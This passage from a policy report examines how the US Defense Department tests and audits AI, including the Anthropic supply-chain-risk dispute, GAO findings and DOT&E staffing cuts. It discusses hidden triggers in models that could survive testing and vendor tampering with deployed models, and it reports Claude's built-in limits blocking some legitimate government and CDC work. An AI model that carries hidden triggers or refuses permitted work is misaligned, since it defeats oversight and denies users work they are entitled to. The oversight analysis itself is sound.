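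GAO also describes guidance from the White House budget office that agencies should test with data that the vendor can't access and that closely resembles what the system will encounter in use. This is the same idea as the secret dataset in DoD's testing manual. The guidance is hard to follow when the model runs on the vendor's servers, because every test question passes through them. DoD can run the model on servers it controls, or it can forbid the vendor by contract to keep the questions, though it would then have to trust the vendor to comply.

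GAO chose the 13 cases for variety, so they don't show how common these problems are. But it found that DoD had no systematic way to record what its buyers learned. The office that buys the summariser may therefore never learn about a clause that worked for Maven. DoD agreed to change its policies.

### "Any lawful use"

Contracts also determine what DoD may do with a model. In his January 2026 strategy for the Department of War, Secretary Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until early July, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. The purpose was to prevent suppliers' usage policies from limiting lawful military applications.

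DoD's case is mainly about democracy. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law, and courts can enforce it, but none of them chose the head of an AI company. DoD's case is also practical, because if five suppliers set five different sets of limits, a planner has to know which model each tool uses, and a dispute over what a limit means could start mid-operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses this uncertainty. He filed a court brief on DoD's side, and accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier taking the business and keeping control over lawful military uses.

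The suppliers base their case for restrictions partly on what they know about their own models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told DoD in emails now in the district court's record that the company's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also opposed mass surveillance of Americans, because AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and because Claude might collect more about people than its user intended.

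Testing could help settle Anthropic's objection to weapons use but not its objection to surveillance. If DoD measured how often Claude selected the wrong target in realistic conditions, and the rate was low enough, Anthropic's stated reason for the limit on weapons would largely disappear. The objection to surveillance would remain even if Claude made no mistakes, because a more accurate system would be better at watching people.

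"Any lawful use" is also in tension with DoD's reliable principle, which calls for defined uses that DoD can test. The clause only grants permission, and nobody could write a test plan for "any lawful use." DoD can follow both if it treats the clause as the outer limit and defines and tests each use separately. The risk is that an office will treat permission to use a model for targeting as evidence that the model is good at it.

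### How the dispute with Anthropic went

Anthropic's terms for DoD had always barred the two disputed uses, and for most of that time DoD did not treat this as a security problem. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during discussions about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, DoD asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on those two uses.

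On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. On 27 February the president ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that DoD would label it a supply chain risk. Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that DoD made two such designations under different statutes, so two courts heard the case.

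The dispute over the risk was largely about verification. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for DoD, also wrote the memorandum justifying the label. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that DoD would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". Anthropic produced evidence that it had no access to deployed models, and DoD did not rebut it. DoD then relied on a narrower concern that the company might secretly tamper with the next version before delivering it.

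On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that DoD had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also noted that DoD tests every new version before using it, and that it had not explained in its records why those tests would fail to reveal drift or hidden bias.

By contrast, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for DoD's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Two of them had expressed doubts about the technology at a hearing in May, where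 Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The judges who worried about a black box had a point, because a hidden trigger could survive DoD's tests. The same is true of every other supplier's model, and DoD conceded to Lin that Claude was technically no riskier than any other. DoD's best reply is that a company that objects to some uses of its model has more reason to interfere with them. That judgment about the company's motives would justify a closer look at Anthropic's next model, but it doesn't make the tests any more reliable for suppliers that DoD trusts.

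### Could either side tell if a limit was broken?

Suppose DoD had accepted Anthropic's two limits. Whether anyone could check them on a classified network depends on where the limit is.

| Where the limit is | How DoD could check it | How the supplier could check it |
|---|---|---|
| In the contract | Audit the prompts and what staff did with the answers | Only if DoD reports to it |
| In a filter that blocks prompts | Send prohibited prompts | Only if it runs the filter or sees its records |
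| In the model's training | Send prohibited prompts | Test its own copy before delivery, without learning whether users later got round the limit |

The district court described the limits on Claude Gov as "purely contractual", so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Its most obvious way to find out about a use was to ask. An Anthropic executive asked a software company that supports DoD about Claude's role in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael listed the questioning among his reasons for calling Anthropic a risk. He also objected to a proposal that DoD would have to telephone Anthropic for permission to make an exception. Anthropic would have learned from such calls only about the uses that DoD chose to mention.

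Limits built into a model are easier to check, but they can block legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners found a workaround.

DoD has the prompts, but even its own auditors would find it hard to check whether staff keep to a contractual limit. Suppose staff send a million prompts a month and ten of them break the limit. Auditors who read 3,000 at random have a 3 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the ten. For each prompt, Claude Gov records a risk score that Anthropic can't see. If eight of the ten were among the 3,000 highest-scoring prompts, auditors could find all eight by reading those 3,000 instead. They would first have to test the scoring software with planted prompts, because it might give a low score to a prompt that breaks the limit.

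The two disputed uses would be especially hard to recognise from single prompts. If 5,000 analysts each look up 40 Americans in a month, with no overlap, they cover 200,000 people, yet each analyst's log may look like ordinary work. Auditors would need to know the totals across all users and the legal authority for each search. A prompt asking Claude to rank ten vehicles as targets looks the same whether an officer reviews the ranking or a drone acts on it without review. To tell which happened, auditors would need the records of the weapon and its command software.

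Cleared auditors who work for neither the programme nor the company could examine these records and tell the supplier only whether DoD had kept to the limit. The supplier would learn nothing about missions, but it would have to trust the auditors. At present it can rely only on DoD's assurances. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that DoD has said it does not intend to use Claude for the two purposes.

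Under an "any lawful use" clause, someone still has to check that each use was lawful, and a tester can't determine that from a prompt either. DoD checks its own compliance with the law, and the supplier has no usage limits of its own to ask about.

### What other laboratories accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that DoD had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with DoD around the time Anthropic lost its place. OpenAI and DoD had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo quoted in the district court's order. The order gives few other details of the terms. Amodei was criticising a rival on the day his company lost its government business, so his judgment is weak evidence. DoD could test such a layer by sending it prohibited prompts. Whether OpenAI could learn the results would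 depend on who operates the layer and who keeps its records.

ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil at the end of August 2026, about eight weeks after Hegseth's deadline for the new contract language. OpenAI and the maker of Grok have therefore probably accepted "any lawful use" or similar terms, perhaps with technical safeguards.

The type of agreement DoD used makes the terms harder to find. In July 2025, DoD signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Agreements of this type are exempt from most federal purchasing rules, and GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency compared with ordinary contracts.

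### What NSPM-11 requires

The president made part of DoD's position government-wide policy in June 2026. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI in national security, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, as reported by Fudan University, links this clause directly to the Anthropic dispute.

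Testers can run the model for a month without any outside connection, set the server's clock forward two years to see whether a licence expires, and compare the model file's fingerprint before and after. Claude Gov, as Lin described it, would probably pass these tests, but they would not reveal a hidden trigger in a new version. It is unclear whether a model trained to refuse some tasks breaks the rule, since a refusal prevents a use.

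The clause fits the "governable" principle, because DoD should control whether the system is switched off. But it also applies to repairs, so a supplier that discovers its model leaks personal data can warn DoD but can't fix the deployed model until officials approve. DoD would need a procedure for approving such fixes within hours rather than months.

Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that show a repeated pattern of conduct that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation" arrangements. DoD's testers could therefore keep access to an excluded company's model, for example to compare it with its replacement.

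The president ordered standard test methods that cover "conformity verification", which presumably means checking that a system matches what the government approved. He also asked for a plan for an AI test range and called for partnerships with companies that may include joint red-teaming. The White House does not require suppliers to hand over weights or training data for testing, so DoD still has to negotiate for them contract by contract.

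Testers who can only query a model depend on the company to tell them frankly where it fails. But a warning that a model isn't ready for some military use can look like a restriction. In the Anthropic case, 38 employees of major AI companies told the district court that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. DoD could reduce that risk by stating in its contracts that a supplier may report a weakness or advise against a use without jeopardizing its business.

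## Have the checks been carried out?

DoD has published a lot about how its staff should check AI systems, but much less about what those checks found. The most direct outside evidence comes from GAO, whose auditors asked ten parts of DoD about one AI use each and reported the results in October 2026. The answers suggest that checking is uneven. However, they are about procedures, and none of the press accounts of the survey mentions GAO testing how any system behaves.

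### What ten offices told GAO

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten organizations as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies that deal with intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction. Their AI uses included agentic AI and automatic target recognition, which does a similar job to the imaginary vehicle marker. Officials answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

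| What GAO asked about | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements that fit the six Responsible AI tenets | Four reported a mismatch |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

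The offices to worry about are probably those that reported no risks, rather than the six that identified some. A careful check of a target recogniser will find some risks, so an office that reports none may not have looked. However, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some projects were at an early stage. Those offices may have had nothing to examine yet.

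At least one system had more than one of these gaps. Of the ten offices, four had identified no risks, four reported a mismatch between their system's requirements and the tenets, and three did not know of a plan to monitor their system. That makes 11 answers, so at least one office must have given more than one.

The three "don't know" answers came from people involved in building the systems. Six months earlier, DoD's operational testing manual had begun requiring a monitoring plan before operational testing, a stage an early project would not have reached. The manual also excludes generative AI, so it might not cover the agentic system.

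### Two versions of one answer

Press accounts differ on what the four offices said about requirements. NPR quotes GAO as reporting that the requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", while EconoTimes reports that no requirements matched the tenets. An official could call a system's requirements "not aligned" even if five out of 20 fit the tenets. NPR's version is probably safer to rely on because it uses GAO's words.

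Both versions are a problem for testers, who check equipment against its requirements. But neither shows that a system breaks the five ethical principles, because the tenets mostly describe how DoD should organise its work. A requirement that crews can clear the marker's boxes within five seconds would support the "governable" principle, but an official might not see how it fits a tenet about the workforce or cooperation with allies.

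The offices may not have broken any formal rule either. Czyz pointed out that the tenets come from a memorandum and are "not a department instruction", although DoD has signalled that its staff should follow them.

Some officials' answers help explain the gaps. A Marine Corps official said Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny. A team building a classified target recogniser may therefore be unable to use CDAO's toolkit on the systems where the team works. An Air Force official said suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, which would make it hard for even a diligent office to satisfy the "traceable" principle.

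### What the survey can't show

GAO warned that its results do not generalise to the rest of DoD. Even if it had picked the ten uses at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. The survey closed five months before Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, so it can't show whether his emphasis on speed changed how offices check their AI. However, GAO's summaries of the ten cases include information up to March 2026.

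The larger limitation is that officials described their own offices. Suppose the office behind the vehicle marker had identified risks, written requirements to address them, planned monitoring and set up an oversight board. It could have answered all of GAO's questions well even if the marker labeled farm trucks as military in one district. The marker could also work well even if the office's answers were poor.

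GAO could learn more from a few documents than from another survey. For each system, it could ask for the latest test report, the error rates by place or group, and one change the office made as a result. An office could send all three within a day if it had done the work, but not if it had only set up a board.

### Who is running Responsible AI?

CDAO and the components are supposed to share what they learn through a Responsible AI Working Council. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that they had been busy with other work, including the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide effort on AI risk.

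Officials from four components said they ran into problems while the council was not meeting that collaboration would have helped with. The Air Force was building its own governance structure at the time and had trouble finding out what other components did, according to Bot Mutiny. It might have learned from the Navy's test plans, whether they were good or bad. The council later resumed meeting, but it still had no charter setting out who does what or how often to meet, and GAO thought the meetings could lapse again.

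CDAO's Responsible AI Division is also understaffed. DoD authorised ten posts in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, and had filled three by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while DoD restructured the office. According to GAO, the division's task was to speed up adoption by building trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring". Three people could write guidance on that but could hardly check how DoD's components apply it to hundreds of systems.

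DoD doesn't know exactly how many AI systems it has, so it can't plan tests for all of them. In February 2026, CDAO counted 378 AI uses from the data it had, but officials said the true number was probably higher.

By April 2026, nearly four years after DoD issued its plan for Responsible AI, CDAO's records showed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort as unfinished. This count is a rough measure of progress because the lines differ so much in size. One of the first that DoD completed was for components to name or hire Responsible AI leads, which a component could do quickly by adding a title to someone's job. Developing a test method for language models would also count as one line, but might take years.

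CDAO's policy branch runs policy "sandboxes", a newer activity that might produce evidence about the systems themselves. In these, several agencies compare AI uses with existing DoD policy and look for gaps, risks and problems with safety or performance. How useful the sandboxes are for testing will depend on whether staff run the software or only read about it.

GAO recommended that DoD give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. A GAO representative told NPR that DoD had agreed to both by email but had done neither by 22 October. Both would help, but neither requires DoD to test any systems.

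### The Inspector General looked at policy

The *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s…* (2024), by DoD's internal watchdog, the Inspector General, was meant to cover both CDAO's policy work and the AI that CDAO bought or developed. The evaluators found enough wrong with the policy work that they covered only that, and said they would consider evaluating the products later.

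CDAO was supposed to have a chartering directive, which sets out an office's duties and powers, by June 2022, but two years later it was still a draft. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it needed and a shortage of staff to publish policy. People in CDAO and in the office of DoD's chief information officer told the evaluators that the lack of policy had caused confusion about CDAO's role.

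DoD has since fixed part of this. CDAO approved an overdue plan for its AI adoption strategy before the evaluation came out, and GAO cites a chartering directive for the office in its 2026 review. The delay still matters for the "responsible" principle, because if a vehicle marker had failed in 2023, an auditor asking which office should have set the rules for testing it might have gotten several answers.

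The evaluators also note that CDAO calls its Responsible AI Toolkit a "voluntary process". Some of the most specific advice on the principles may therefore be in a tool that CDAO doesn't require programmes to use.

### Do testers get involved early enough?

An ethical principle is easiest to test if somebody turns it into a requirement before the contract is signed. For GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), published that December, auditors compared DoD's policies for testing weapons with four practices that they had drawn from leading companies:

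- involving testers early, including in decisions about how to buy the system;
- testing in repeated cycles as the design changes;
- using digital twins (detailed virtual copies of a product) and digital threads (linked records of its design and data);
- collecting feedback from users throughout development.

DoD's policies reflected these practices best for software and urgent purchases. The policies mostly left out the practices for major weapons and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and new equipment. These two routes account for most of what DoD spends on weapons. GAO found the same gap in the documents of the weapon programmes it reviewed. It made 13 recommendations, of which DoD accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

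The review covers weapons in general, not AI or ethics. It is still relevant to the vehicle marker because, if a tester joins after the contract is signed, the supplier may have no duty to provide error rates by district. The programme can then pay to add the measure or go without it.

Weapons programmes often blame delays on problems that testers found, but GAO argues that many of these programmes started with unrealistic plans and that testing only revealed this. If so, cutting the tests would leave the units that use the weapons to discover those problems.

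In November 2025 Hegseth ordered DoD to modernise its test facilities, simplify its testing requirements and reduce test oversight. The first two changes could fit GAO's advice. GAO had finished its draft by then and did not assess the order.

### The cuts to DOT&E

Hegseth had already cut the office that oversees operational testing (DOT&E). The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memorandum dated 27 May, limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with no more than one senior executive. The memorandum also ended the office's contractor support within a week. DOT&E could ask for contractors again after 60 days, but the Deputy Secretary would review the request.

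Sources give different figures for DOT&E's staff before the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Defense One put the workforce at 94. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) adds up to 89 posts before the cuts, possibly because it leaves out the two directorates that closed.

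| Area of DOT&E | Civilian posts, May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber team is nearly back to its former size, while the land team has about a quarter of its former posts. None of the areas is devoted to AI, so the five staff who cover the Army's trucks, rifles and missiles would presumably also look at an AI-enabled vehicle.

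DOT&E also oversees fewer programmes than before, down from 265 to 173, but its staff shrank faster, from 126 posts to 45. It now has almost four programmes for each post, up from about two.

The cuts also made the remaining work harder. DOT&E lost access to a contractor's database of test results for about two months, according to GAO, and has fewer secure rooms for discussing classified programmes. A targeting system's error rates are likely to be classified, so having fewer secure rooms would limit who could review them.

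### Why DoD made the cuts, and why critics object

Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in DOT&E, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. In a statement reported by MeriTalk, the DoD said the reorganisation would return the office to its role as an oversight body and give the services and combatant commands "greater trust".

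This argument has some merit, because the services' own operational test agencies plan and run the tests. They can still fly the vehicle marker with ordinary crews even if DOT&E has only 45 civilians. GAO also found that the reorganisation streamlined some of the office's processes.

The main objection is that the services have an interest in the result. Each operational test agency answers to the chief of a service that may badly want the weapon, whereas DOT&E answers to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress strengthened the law on DOT&E in 1986 after unrealistic tests of whether the Bradley Fighting Vehicle could survive attack, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, which campaigns against government waste.

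Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, complained in a letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) that DOT&E had dropped 94 programmes from its oversight list in August 2025, including the Army's new assault helicopter and several missile-warning systems. They also said that DoD had refused to give Congress the analysis behind the cuts. They valued the dropped weapons at $74.5 billion or more. A fault that raised the cost of those weapons by half a per cent would cancel out a year's savings, although nobody can know whether DOT&E would have caught it.

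Warren and Norcross also cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation for DOT&E's decision to oversee the Golden Dome missile shield, but their letter offers little other evidence. GAO found more ordinary reasons for removals, including programme mergers and DOT&E's own judgment that some programmes no longer needed oversight.

According to Military Times, DOT&E's staff told GAO's auditors that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", but GAO did not identify a fielded weapon with such shortfalls. Such a case would be hard to find, because the people who would have documented the shortfalls no longer work at DOT&E.

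### How independent are the testers now?

The law makes DOT&E independent, but the Secretary of Defense removed most of its staff with a two-page memorandum. Congress responded in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties, though how much is enough is open to argument.

The president normally nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. Hegseth instead appointed Carroll Quade, formerly the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to perform the director's duties, and Quade was still doing so in March 2026. Quade has long experience in testing, but an acting official whom the Secretary chose is in a weaker position to deliver a verdict the Secretary dislikes.

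DOT&E also lost its deputy directors, senior civilians whose rank was closer to that of the generals and admirals who run weapon programmes. According to a second letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), GAO found that the deputies' rank had helped to make the military departments take the office seriously. A more junior official who finds that a marker mislabels farm trucks may have trouble getting a meeting with the officers who run the programme.

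Many programmes receive no such oversight. Military Times reported that DOT&E had only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes on its list in February 2026, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Some DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain tests. A service that wanted to field an AI-enabled drone quickly would have a reason to do so.

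DOT&E's new approach to testing could also affect its independence. In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Quade writes that testers may have to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. He wants evaluators to use data from a system's whole life, including the contractor's own tests. GAO also wants testers to join early. For the marker, this could mean evidence from thousands more flights.

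A contractor chooses which conditions to test and may leave out the ones in which its product does badly. A tester who has worked alongside the developers for two years may also be reluctant to fail their system. DOT&E could reduce both problems by using the contractor's data to decide what to test and basing its verdict on trials that the contractor did not plan.

### Has DOT&E published a verdict on any system's ethics?

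In the same introduction, Quade describes AI as one of the technologies that testers must keep up with, and as a threat that test ranges must be able to simulate. He does not mention the five principles, but he wants better surveys of operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, which could provide some evidence on the "responsible" principle.

The report's main chapters cover the services and their programmes, and none is devoted to AI or ethics. The systems it lists include DoD's electronic health records and the Army's personnel and pay system, which hold the kind of files the imaginary records summariser would read. If DoD added a summariser to either system, DOT&E would already have a place to report on it.

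Neither Quade's introduction nor press accounts of GAO's survey mention a published evaluation of a named system against the five principles. An unpublished one may exist in a classified report or a programme's chapter. DoD's manual has no separate verdict on the principles, so someone who reads that a targeting system is "effective" cannot know whether anyone measured its bias.

Checking has also become harder because DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore them. They pointed out that the law requires an unclassified, unrestricted version for Congress when the director's report is classified or restricted. That law lets Congress see what testers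 found, but a researcher who wants to know whether DOT&E has ever tested an AI system for bias would have to find copies of the reports elsewhere.
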